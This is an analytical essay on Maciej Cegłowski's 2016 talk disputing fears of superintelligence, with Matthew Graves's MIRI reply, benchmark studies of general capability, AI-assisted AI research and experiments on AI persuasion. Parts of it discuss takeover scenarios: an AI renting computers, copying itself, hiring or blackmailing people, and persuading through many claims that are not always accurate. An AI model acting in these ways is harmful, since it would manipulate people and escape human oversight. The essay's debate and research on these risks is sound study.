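# Maciej Cegłowski's "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People" and the limits of intelligence

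## The 2016 talk and the argument it answers

*Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* is a talk that Maciej Cegłowski gave at Web Camp Zagreb on 29 October 2016 and later put on his website as text. It argues against the fear that a self-improving machine could overpower humanity. In *This Guy Right Here*, Cegłowski introduces himself as a former painter and "computer guy", born in Warsaw in 1975, who has written the blog Idle Words since 2002. He also founded the paid bookmarking site Pinboard, which he has run on his own since 2009.

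A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. In the usual account, one might arise through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and then uses the improved design to improve it again. If each improvement led quickly to the next, the result would be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that this could happen and could end very badly. Cegłowski targets the book because people with money and influence had come to believe it, among them Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and many Silicon Valley investors.

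Cegłowski begins with an older worry about a runaway reaction, that the first atomic bomb test in 1945 could set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei, forced together hard enough, fuse into magnesium and a helium nucleus and release 17.7 million electronvolts. The physicists needed to know whether this reaction would sustain itself in air. They calculated a satisfactory margin of safety, and could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly simple and well understood. Near the end of the talk, Cegłowski says the science of mind is, by comparison, about where alchemy was in the seventeenth century. The alchemists worked hard and asked good questions, but they lacked instruments precise enough for the discoveries they needed, and some of their best clues misled them.

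### The six premises

Cegłowski lists six premises that he says Bostrom's argument needs.

1. Thinking minds exist. Human beings have them, so minds are possible.
2. The brain is an ordinary, if extraordinarily complicated, arrangement of matter. With enough knowledge and technology, engineers could copy its structure and reproduce its behaviour in electronics. Cegłowski notes that the physicist Roger Penrose, who thinks quantum effects matter to the mind, would object, and so would people who think a brain needs a soul.
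3. Many kinds of mind are possible. Human intelligence, speed and biases are products of one evolutionary history, and other minds could differ from ours in all of them.
4. Computers can still get much smaller and faster. The premise concerns what physics allows, which is several more orders of magnitude, and it can hold even if the industry's actual progress slows.
5. A machine mind would work on the time scale of electronics, in microseconds where a brain takes hours. It could also redesign itself and move into the new version without having to grow up and go to school again.
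6. Whatever its goals, an AI would want to improve itself, and so would redesign itself over and over.

The first three premises imply that a mind better than the human one is possible, and the fourth that hardware could run it. The last two lead to the intelligence explosion. While the machine is less capable than its designers, people do the design work at human speed. Once it reaches their level, it can take over the work at electronic speed, and each new version is a better designer than the one before. The process stops only at some natural limit, which might be far above human intelligence. By then, the argument goes, the machine understands people well enough to persuade them to give it factories, custom DNA or an internet connection.

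Cegłowski's example is a robot that tells jokes. A team rewrites its software every day, and each day it tells them a joke. The first ones are feeble (what's grey and can't swim? a castle), but the robot gets better, develops good instincts about what is funny, and begins to advise on its own redesign. Eventually it is funnier than anyone around it. Then the researchers go home for the weekend. The robot no longer has to wait for them, so it recompiles itself repeatedly, as fast as the hardware permits, concentrating on the part of itself that is good at optimising. By Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human who ever lived. It greets the researchers with a joke and they die laughing, as does everyone else who tries to communicate with it. Some people manage to send messages begging it to stop, and it explains that it doesn't care whether they live or die, since its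 goal is just to be funny. Once humanity is gone, it sets off across the galaxy to find new audiences.

Cegłowski calls this a caricature, told to "vaccinate" his listeners against the argument, but it outlines the argument fairly faithfully. Nobody gives the robot a malicious goal, and it never acquires one. It combines enormous intelligence with a trivial aim, which the orthogonality thesis allows by claiming that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The weekend matters because progress no longer depends on slow human designers. The absurd step from being very good at jokes to being able to kill with them corresponds to a serious step from intelligence to leverage, the ability to turn thinking into effects in the world through persuasion, money, tools or force. The six premises don't include the claim that a far more intelligent machine would have leverage.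 Bostrom's conclusion also depends on that claim, and Cegłowski disputes it in several of his objections.

The list also leaves out a condition that Cegłowski points out later in the talk. A "hard takeoff", the jump from human level to superintelligence in a very short time, requires the AI to have some feature that it can optimise repeatedly and that makes it better at self-improvement each time. A drive to improve is not enough if later redesigns are much harder than the first.

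His sixth premise, that every general intelligence will want to improve itself, is also stronger than Bostrom's own claim. Matthew Graves makes this correction in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that praises Cegłowski for laying out the full argument well. Bostrom holds that self-improvement, where feasible, is a useful subgoal for many different goals. For example, a machine built to prove theorems and a machine built to sell shoes would both do better if they were more intelligent. Graves treats the misstatement as minor, but it affects what would rebut the argument. A single brilliant mind with no desire to improve itself would refute Cegłowski's version but not Bostrom's. Bostrom's version also supports a weaker conclusion, since it doesn't guarantee that any particular machine will try to improve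 itself.

### What Cegłowski concedes

Cegłowski grants much of this. He says most people can easily accept the second premise, and he argues for the third in his own voice. Someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age, he says, might have thought that nothing could go faster. A motorcycle goes faster, but evolution had to produce humans before they could build one. In the same way, there may be minds vastly smarter than ours that evolution on Earth could never reach but engineers could.

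Cegłowski says that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. He thinks some natural limit probably exists, but sees no reason in principle to believe that people are anywhere near it. He says the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and calls this "an empirical question that we don't know how to answer."

Cegłowski allowed from the start that minds sixty thousand times smarter than ours may be possible, so his case does not rest on a ceiling near human ability. A machine that beats every human at chess or mathematics would not count against it. Evidence against his case would have to concern how machines get better, or what their ability lets them do to people who resist.

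The concession fits awkwardly with his first objection, in which he doubts that intelligence is a quantity, because "twice as smart" means something only if it is one. He also suggests there that any mind much smarter than a human might be crippled by despair or lost in contemplation, which would amount to a practical ceiling. But he offers this only as a possibility no one can rule out, and he does not develop it.

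### Inside and outside arguments

Before he objects to anything, Cegłowski explains why he distrusts his own reactions to arguments of this type. In his twenties he lived in Vermont and often drove home at night through the forest, listening to Art Bell, a radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists. He would arrive terrified, or pull over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. From this he learned that he is very easy to persuade, and scenarios about AI give him the same feeling. He found the experience described in an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on what Alexander calls epistemic learned helplessness. As a young man Alexander had read a series of crank histories and believed each in turn, then believed the rebuttals. The histories contradicted one another, so they could not all be true, and he concluded that he could not trust his own judgement of them.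 (Alexander, who does take AI risk seriously, wrote a parody in reply to Cegłowski.)

Cegłowski then distinguishes two ways to judge a strange claim. In his example, people in funny robes come to the door and say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years and that humanity must prepare. Taking the inside view means judging the claim by the arguments for it, so the listener asks how the visitors know and why the UFO is coming. After an hour, their case may seem airtight. Taking the outside view means judging the claim by what it resembles, who believes it and how similar claims have fared. The visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in the listener's experience suggests a cult. They will have a brilliant argument for ignoring that impression, but accepting it would mean relying on the inside view again.

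He then argues against the fear of superintelligence from both sides. The eleven inside arguments are the arguments from woolly definitions, Stephen Hawking's cat, Einstein's cat, emus, "Slavic pessimism", complex motivations, actual AI, his roommate, brain surgery, childhood and *Gilligan's Island*, the American television comedy about castaways.

The outside arguments concern how the belief affects the people who hold it and the industry they run. Cegłowski says they should make a listener hesitate even if the inside arguments fail, so refuting all eleven inside arguments would still leave half of the talk unanswered. However, an outside argument can only lower one's confidence in a claim, not show where the reasoning goes wrong.

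Both halves of the talk reflect Cegłowski's complaint that worrying about superintelligence draws attention away from more urgent ethical questions in machine learning. He thinks these are about people exploiting other people, carelessness that builds immoral behaviour into automated systems, and surveillance. Returning to the bomb, he says it is as if the physicists had worried only about igniting the atmosphere and forgotten that they were also making nuclear weapons.

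### Reception

The talk found a large audience two months after Cegłowski gave it in Zagreb. A December 2016 thread about it on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, drew 580 comments. That month Boing Boing, a widely read group blog, published an approving article by a science fiction writer who had co-written a novel on the theme. The writer called superintelligence a "fundamentally evidence-free, fuzzy idea" and argued that the very rich tell the story of AI in a way that makes their own position look natural and inevitable.

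The most thorough answer was the reply published on MIRI's blog in January 2017. MIRI is a research nonprofit in Berkeley that works to make smarter-than-human AI beneficial, and the talk had mocked that whole field. The institute's author page lists the reply under Matthew Gray, but MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announces Matthew Graves as a new staff writer and calls the reply his first piece for the blog. Graves is the correct surname. He gives it in *User:Vaniver*, his user page on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, and says there that he is a writer at MIRI and a former data scientist.

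Graves follows the order of the talk, with eleven answers to the inside arguments and eleven to the outside ones, a count that includes the comparison with alchemy. He thinks worry about distant dangers is more likely to draw attention to near ones than away from them. He finishes with five propositions and says he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he stopped believing any of them. The first two are that a mind can grow in power without growing in benevolence, and that, other things being equal, more computational ability brings more power. The third is that such ability can feed back into self-improvement, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years. The doubling time is the boldest claim of the five and the easiest to check against events. The last two are that there are strong economic incentives to build autonomous agents that maximise an assigned objective, and that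 a general problem-solver would be easier to engineer without empathy than with it.

In academic writing, the talk has served as a catalogue of objections. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorts the arguments against worrying about AI into six categories and says his survey builds on earlier lists by Alan Turing, Seth Baum, Stuart Russell and Cegłowski. He criticizes the talk as an example of people listening to web developers on a subject outside their training, and quotes several of its insults, including "AI weenies" and "megalomaniacal". He also counts "alchemists" as an insult, but this is a misreading, because Cegłowski applies that comparison to everyone's understanding of the mind, including his own.

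Discussion revived in June 2026, when the user thoughtpeddler (2026) posted the talk to Hacker News again. One commenter praised it as a rare critique that understands the case for AI doom, then rejected its objections one by one. Another thought both sides' arguments were out of date, since the real troubles had turned out to be flattery, confident error and enormous data centres. A third returned to the nitrogen calculation and observed that nobody has the equivalent numbers for AI. This is a fair point against Cegłowski, because no one can certify a margin of safety without that calculation. A day later, Boing Boing published a short summary, *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*, which describes Cegłowski as arguing that intelligence isn't "a single dial you can crank". That image does not appear in the talk.

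In an undated CV on his website, apparently from 2026 because it mentions seventeen years of solo work, Cegłowski says he wants to work on the "social and civilizational consequences of AI" for employers who recognise that the technology is transformative but are uneasy about the "cramped terms of the current debate". He uses AI tools for testing, maintenance and new features on Pinboard. None of this retracts the talk, in which he said that machine intelligence would change the world in profound ways. The CV still lists the talk among his highlights, with the wrong year, as a critique of "hard takeoff scenarios".

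## Whether intelligence is one quantity that a machine can keep increasing

In his inside arguments, Cegłowski doubts both that intelligence is a single quantity and that a machine could keep increasing its own. These doubts are easy to confuse, but either could be right without the other. An intelligence explosion only requires a machine to keep getting better at designing AI, whatever happens to its other talents, so it could happen even if intelligence isn't a single quantity. And a measurable quantity, such as a ship's top speed, can still become too expensive to increase.

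### Woolly definitions

Cegłowski complains that "general intelligence" has no fixed meaning. People use it for human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, the ability to model human behaviour, proficiency with language, or the capacity to make correct predictions. He is most suspicious of treating it like processor speed. A fast computer can emulate a slower one however differently the two are built, and believers in superintelligence assume that a smart enough mind could emulate a human one in the same way. He says we don't know whether intelligence can be maximised, because we can define it only by pointing to ourselves. The human level might be a trade-off, where gaining more of one ability means losing some of another.

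Confusing different abilities with a single quantity could matter in Cegłowski's story of the joke-telling robot, which works only if the robot's skill at redesigning itself and its understanding of people improve together.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, developed this doubt at length in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He objects to Bostrom's picture of intelligence as a line from small animals up to geniuses, which he compares to the old ladder of evolution. He prefers to picture evolution as a disk with bacteria, cockroaches and people all on the rim, because every living species has been evolving for equally long. He likewise sees intelligence as a bundle of many kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do, and nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla. He concludes that "smarter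 than humans" is a meaningless concept. He also argues that engineers can't optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist.

A machine can meaningfully be called smarter than people even if intelligence isn't one quantity. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses baseball to explain why. Playing centre field takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting, but every major-league centre fielder is better at it than the writer because they are better at each of these skills. Likewise, a mind that outdid people on every dimension would clearly be smarter than they are. The comparison doesn't settle whether a mind that is ahead on some dimensions and behind on others is smarter, and the writer expects machines to be like that for a long time.

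Kelly's rule about specialists has fared worse. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post from the research institute Epoch AI, notes that language models trained on fairly miscellaneous web text overtook specialised programs at the language tasks those programs were built for. A trade-off may still exist somewhere, but it did not stop a general system from doing better on those tasks.

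Graves answers Cegłowski by distinguishing vague words from ambiguous ones. An argument goes wrong when a word changes meaning between steps, and he knows of no place where Bostrom lets this happen. He thinks the debate would barely change if people named the abilities they meant instead of saying "general intelligence". People who have more working memory or think faster do better at almost every demanding mental task. Whatever makes humans better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines must have evolved to solve other problems, since the brain has no module for marine engineering. This is good evidence that very general abilities can exist, but it comes from brains, so it doesn't settle whether a machine's abilities would be correlated in the same way.

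Scott Alexander defends imprecise concepts in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, a 2023 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He compares intelligence to physical strength. Different measures of strength correlate, and everyone understands what it means for one person to be stronger than another, even though nobody has an exact definition of strength and a person can have strong legs and weak arms. The "bitter lesson" is the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general learning methods supplied with more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. Alexander therefore thinks engineers have made progress by treating intelligence as something one can have more of. One reader correctly replied that the essay establishes only that AI can become more intelligent over time, not that there will be an explosion, so the second doubt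 needs separate treatment.

### How far abilities rise together in AI models

In 2016 both sides had to argue from people and animals. Researchers can now check whether AI models that do well on one benchmark, a standard test of AI, also do well on others. Epoch AI compared how models rank on different benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types, so a model that is good at coding is usually good at mathematics too.

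Principal component analysis measures the overall pattern by finding the weighted sum of all the scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If twelve tests had nothing in common, that sum would capture little more than a twelfth of the variation. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) found that it captured 79% across twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations, each being one model at one setting. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for a single factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks, but its data come from the same firm, so the two results are not independent. The figure is about half in Epoch AI's more varied collection. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40 to 60% as the usual figure for human test batteries.

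On most of these counts, AI models look more one-dimensional than people do, partly because the samples span several years. New models beat old ones at almost everything, so all abilities rise together in such samples even if companies improved each one separately. Two analyses that subtracted the trend over time still found a large common factor, though a smaller one. In Zhu's, the leading factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from about 75% to 60%, although the size of the drop is very uncertain with so few configurations. In Krakauer's, which covered 19 models on five benchmarks, the leading component's share of all variation fell from 90% to 77%.

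The general component doesn't capture everything. Zhu tried to predict how models would score on benchmarks that imitate paid work, using only their scores on the other tests. A simple average of those scores explained 77% of the variation, and three separate factors explained 81%. That small advantage reversed when he used a different family of prediction methods. Krakauer found that with the general component removed, competition mathematics and graduate-level science still rose together, as did school arithmetic and coding. He reports that the general component's share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when models specialised in reasoning arrived. The 64% figure rests on four models, which he says are too few to confirm the fall.

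Even a dominant common factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so raising it improves everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers spend money on each. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. Epoch's evidence for the contingent case is a weak second component that distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong at carrying out tasks on a computer but unexceptional at vision and advanced mathematics. This fits Anthropic's known priorities. The evidence is slight, as Epoch says, but the distinction matters a great deal for self-improvement. In the deep case, a machine could work on one thing and become better at persuasion, engineering and AI design together, whereas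 in the contingent case it would need suitable training data for each skill.

How often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly is a clear exception to the general pattern. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on its overall index, but on the firm's test of factual knowledge, the model guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked lower overall, guessed on 4% of such questions in the firm's October results. Evidently, a more capable model doesn't automatically guess less. But a low guessing rate isn't simply another kind of intelligence either, because a model can achieve it by declining nearly every hard question. In September the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers, at 67%. When the firm combines knowledge and avoidance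 of guessing into one score, that score does rise with the other benchmarks, according to Zhu's data.

All these analyses compare models with one another, so they would miss a weakness that every model shared. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* considers that possibility. It builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of a "savant" AI, which is superhuman in some areas and far below human level in others. It rejects the assumption that AI must move in a line from narrow skill to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. Kelly's picture holds up better in this form, because models that are easy to rank against each other can still be hard to rank against a person.

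Benchmarks don't give "twice as smart" a meaning either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain, Atanasov et al., 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty, and Epoch publishes a continuously updated version. By convention, that version gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Its zero is arbitrary, so a model with 300 points would not be twice as capable as GPT-5. Cegłowski was right that nobody has a unit of intelligence, but a machine doesn't need one to improve itself.

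### Brain surgery

In his argument from brain surgery, Cegłowski questions how an AI could keep improving itself. He says he can't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he is the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived, because brains are too interconnected. He thinks the evidence points to AI being the same. If so, an AI would have no feature that could be improved repeatedly, which a hard takeoff requires.

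Graves replies that this is one of the obvious ways people and machines might differ. A person who discovers a better design for neurons can't install it, but an AI system that finds a more efficient way to do a neural network's arithmetic can patch its own code, restart and run faster, or copy itself with the change included. Faster hardware would help with every task, and a better learning algorithm would help with every new subject. He admits there are limits, since all the computing power in the universe could not break a 2048-bit encryption key by brute force.

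Cegłowski is talking about the trained network, whose billions of numbers nobody can read like a program, while Graves is talking about the code and hardware that train and run it, which engineers understand and revise all the time. Graves's approach avoids editing the network directly, but the most valuable improvement, a better learning algorithm, usually requires training a new network. That takes computing power and time, so a machine that improves its successor this way can't do so thousands of times in a weekend.

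### Actual AI

In his argument from actual AI, Cegłowski said in 2016 that AI was succeeding because companies trained relatively simple neural networks on massive amounts of data, and that radical advances in algorithms contributed little. He said the trained systems were opaque and could be made "better" only by retraining them on more data. Graves barely contests this. He says it may be true, though it may not, and points out that one can prepare for smarter-than-human AI without believing that it is imminent.

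Cegłowski's account of what would work was very good. Large networks trained on vast amounts of data produced the language models of the following decade. But if he meant that such a crude method would not lead to general ability, he was wrong. Methods also mattered more than he allowed. Krakauer dates a new period from September 2024, when companies released models that work through a problem in steps and use more computation while answering. Data remained central, but its source began to change. Epoch AI describes developers investing heavily in practice environments for particular industries, where a model learns by attempting tasks.

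### Childhood

In his argument from childhood, Cegłowski says that intelligent creatures need years of contact with the world. A machine might learn faster, but events in the world take seconds or longer, and the first AI would have only humans to learn from, at human speed. He adds that more intelligent animals have longer childhoods. He expects that people would have to look after an AI for decades.

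Graves replies that a machine can collect many lives' worth of experience at once. He imagines an old doctor who has seen 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years. That makes 100,000 visits, about as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A year contains roughly 2,430 such periods, each equal to a 20-year career, so one year of the service's records would hold nearly 50,000 years of medical practice.

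The arithmetic is correct, but it counts cases, not everything a doctor learns from them. More records don't make a disease progress faster, so learning which patients survive for ten years after a new operation still takes ten years. Records also contain only the treatments that doctors chose and the details they wrote down, so they are weak evidence about what an untried treatment would do, and somebody has to run a trial to find out.

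Graves's other example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He guesses that it had played about as many training games as Lee. This is far too low, because DeepMind's paper describes training one of its networks on positions from 30 million separate games of self-play. AlphaGo needed far more practice than a person but got it quickly, because a computer can play a complete game of Go without waiting for events in the outside world. The same holds for much of mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer at once. Medicine and politics have no such simulator. Cegłowski's objection is therefore strong in those areas and weak in the ones closest to AI design, although training a large network to test an idea still takes time. Even where learning is slow, only the first system has to go through it, since its makers can then copy it.

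### AI that helps to build AI

Graves wrote in 2017 that people were only starting to use machine learning to improve machine learning, a loop that has since produced measured results with Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. According to DeepMind's paper on the system, AlphaEvolve found a way to speed up one of the calculations used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. The first result is almost exactly Graves's example of more efficient arithmetic, and it shows that an AI system can help improve the process that produces it.

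AlphaEvolve doesn't demonstrate a self-sustaining loop. People chose the problems and wrote the tests, and a saving of 1% does little to help the next system find another. To tell whether such a loop exists, one would have to measure how each gain compares with the one before. If a first gain of 1% led to one of half a percent, then a quarter, with each gain half the last, the total would level off at about 2%. If every round brought a further 1%, capability would double after about 70 rounds. Progress would be faster than exponential only if the percentage gains themselves grew. Much stronger models have taken on more of the work since 2025, so AlphaEvolve's figures don't show the most that AI can now contribute.

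The time each round of the feedback loop takes matters as much as the gain it produces. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time and argues that earlier work neglected it. Seventy rounds take ten weeks at one a day and seventy years at one a year. Graves expected doubling times closer to weeks than to years. If each new generation took six months to build, then for capability to double every month, each generation would have to be 64 times as capable as the last, on whatever scale one used.

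Forethought also finds that the most extreme form of explosion, in which growth approaches infinity at a fixed date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models had suggested. Growth could still be faster than exponential while remaining finite at every date, so the danger would remain even if the most extreme model failed. But a reader of Alexander's essay who had worked in drug development recalled that new drugs became harder to find even as the techniques improved, and expected the same of AI. AI research could follow either pattern, because its problems get harder as its researchers get better.

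Ho and colleagues propose using their capability scale to detect the kind of sudden acceleration that automated research might cause. Detecting an acceleration would not establish its cause, however. On Krakauer's measure of general ability, progress sped up around the middle of 2024, and he connects this with models that reason at length before they answer, a technique that human researchers had developed.

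## Stephen Hawking's cat: how much power intelligence gives over the world

However intelligent a machine became, it could threaten people only if it had power over the world. Four of Cegłowski's inside arguments question whether it would have that power. In the first, Stephen Hawking, whose illness had left him almost unable to move, wants his cat to get into its carrier. This argument has four premises.

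1. Hawking is far more intelligent than the cat.
2. If the cat doesn't want to go in, he can't persuade it, and he still couldn't if he had devoted his career to cats instead of physics.
3. A new AI would be in a similar position. It would sit on a server without a body, and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted.
4. If the gap in intelligence were big enough, the AI might be no better at thinking like a human than people are at thinking like cats.

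Superior intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee control. Cegłowski expects the objection that choosing a disabled man is cheating, and answers that an AI would start out with much the same disability. He then replaces Hawking with Albert Einstein, whom he describes as burly and muscular. Einstein would have to use brute force, which has nothing to do with intelligence. Even then the cat might do pretty well, so intelligence and a strong body together might not be enough to control it.

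Graves disputes that software on a server is helpless. With an internet connection, it could trade shares, open an email account, telephone people in a synthetic voice, rent more computers and copy itself onto them. If it needed a cat in a carrier, it could hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, just as Hawking could have asked one of his assistants. Given time, Einstein could use operant conditioning instead of force, rewarding the cat first for approaching the carrier and later for stepping inside.

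The more important difference is that people, unlike cats, cooperate with strangers and act on abstract ideas. As Graves points out, this means someone with only a text channel can persuade, hire or blackmail them. This is a good reply, but the same abilities also help people to resist, because they can share their experiences, spot a manipulator, warn each other and pass a law.

The weakest premise is that an AI might model people badly. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, while Hawking had no writing by cats to learn from. People also find cats hard to read because cats have different senses and instincts, probably not because of the size of the gap in intelligence. Dogs are closer to cats in intelligence and don't seem to understand them any better.

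### The Emu War

Cegłowski's argument from emus is that even groups of people using "all their wiles and technology" can lose to less intelligent creatures. In his telling, Australia decided in the 1930s to massacre its emus and sent troops with machine guns mounted on fast pickup trucks. The birds avoided pitched battles, dispersed and won.

The real operation was much smaller. In 1932 about 20,000 emus moved into the wheat country of Western Australia, and farmers, many of them former soldiers, asked for machine guns. The government sent three soldiers with two guns, according to Toy (2024), in *The bizarre story of when Australia went to war with emus—and lost*. They tried mounting a gun on a truck, but it couldn't keep up with the birds. Garner Gore (2016), in *Looking back*, estimates that they killed between 50 and 200 emus in the first week, using about 2,500 rounds. The defence minister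 then withdrew the guns, and the Auckland Star's *WIN FOR EMUS* (1932) reported that a heckler in parliament said the emus had won every round so far.

That verdict has lasted, although the soldiers were back within days and did somewhat better. *The Great Emu War of 1932*, an article by the American hunting and outdoors company MeatEater, draws on the historian Murray Johnson for its account of the second campaign. By then the emus had worked out the range of the guns and often stayed just beyond it. But drought forced them to water, where the soldiers were eventually killing about 100 a week. Their commander claimed 986 kills from 9,860 rounds, which is hard to believe because it is exactly one kill for every ten rounds. Johnson thinks the shooting probably made the crop losses worse, because frightened birds trampled the wheat as they fled.

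Bounty hunting killed more emus than the soldiers did. Western Australia had paid a bounty on emus since 1923, and hunters claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934, or about 2,200 a week. One district alone had paid for more than 4,000 heads by September 1935, according to The Press' *EMUS INVADE FARM LANDS* (1935), though farmers were still asking for machine guns again. The hunters were no cleverer than the soldiers, but there were far more of them, spread over a whole state, and the government had recruited them simply by offering money. This is much closer to what Graves imagines an AI doing than to anything in Cegłowski's version of the story.

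Garner Gore calls the bounty the most effective measure and says that people killed around 284,700 emus in the state between 1945 and 1960. But Discover Wildlife's *Australian officials declared war on this giant bird after it destroyed crops* says that the bounty, too, had little impact on the population, and that efforts now focus on fencing, including a barrier 1,200 kilometres long. Australia still has more than 600,000 wild emus, which the law has protected since 1999. People never gained control of the emus, but their main aim was to save the wheat, and they can do that with a fence, without having to outsmart the birds.

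Graves thinks repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptive side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now have traps, poison and birth control. The Australians' fight against emus mostly supports him, since they kept finding new methods over the years. But they could try again after their humiliating failure in November because the emus had no way to disarm them. If people caught an AI trying and failing to overpower them, they could retrain it, restrict it or switch it off, so it might not get a second attempt.

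### What the animal stories can prove

The cases look less alike once one asks the same four things about each.

| | Hawking and the cat | The soldiers and the emus | An AI and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Speech, which the cat doesn't follow | Two machine guns | Text, voice, payments and software |
| How the target responds | It stays where it is | It scatters and learns the guns' range | People may agree, take the money, get suspicious or pull the plug |
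| Resources | None in the story, though assistants in life | Three men and 10,000 rounds, and later bounties and fences | Whatever its operators allow, plus anything it can earn or steal |
| Time | One trip to the vet | About five weeks, and later decades | As long as nobody stops it |

Hawking fails because he has no way to affect the cat, and the soldiers fail because their weapons suit a massed enemy and the emus don't mass together. An AI has much better ways to affect its target, but that target is also much more capable than a cat or an emu.

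Cegłowski's single example of failure is enough to refute the claim that intelligence is sufficient for power, but not the claim that intelligence usually increases power, which is about what happens across many cases. People usually get their way with cats. They decide where most pet cats live, what the cats eat and whether they breed, and every day people get cats into carriers and take them to the vet.

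Bostrom's conclusion requires a claim between these two. A machine could be dangerous without winning every contest, but it would need more than a slight advantage to overpower a resisting humanity. The conclusion therefore depends on how much power extra intelligence gives in a particular situation, which can't be measured from a story about an animal.

### Gilligan's Island

Cegłowski's argument from *Gilligan's Island* is about resources. The castaways include a brilliant professor who can make a radio out of coconuts, but they can't build a boat. Cegłowski says that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to make microchips again. He thinks people who fear AI treat intelligence as a property of individual minds, when much of it is spread across a civilisation.

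Graves thinks this gets things backwards. Software can be copied, so a server farm is like having one Einstein per circuit board and several villages of Einsteins in a single rack. When one learns something, the rest can have it almost at once, and they all start with humanity's accumulated knowledge.

That answers the part of the argument about lone geniuses, but not the part about the island. The chip designers already have the knowledge and one another's company. They lack factories, pure silicon and electricity, and a thousand more copies of them would lack the same things. The stronger reply is that an AI would start inside a working economy, where it could buy chips that people had made. Its dependence on civilisation would therefore restrain it only if it wanted to do without people. According to Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter about AI research, when an AI could do without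 people depends on humanoid robots. Until then, an AI that wiped out humanity would soon be without working factories or electricity, like the chip designers on the island.

### Experiments on persuasion

In 2016, the claim that a machine could talk people into things was speculation. Researchers have since measured how well chatbots, which have no body and can only talk, as in the cat argument, persuade people.

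*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI models competed with people to persuade 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner who might be a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

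The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control conversation, and the AI moved it another 4.6 points. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children tried to persuade participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group's, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

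The AI seems to have won mainly by writing faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had spent two four-hour sessions practising against it and studying its answers. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at spotting false claims. So an AI may not need to think like a human to persuade one, which is a problem for anyone who relies on Cegłowski's fourth premise. However, participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

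After five to ten months, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on how people responded to a new request for donations about four and a half months later.

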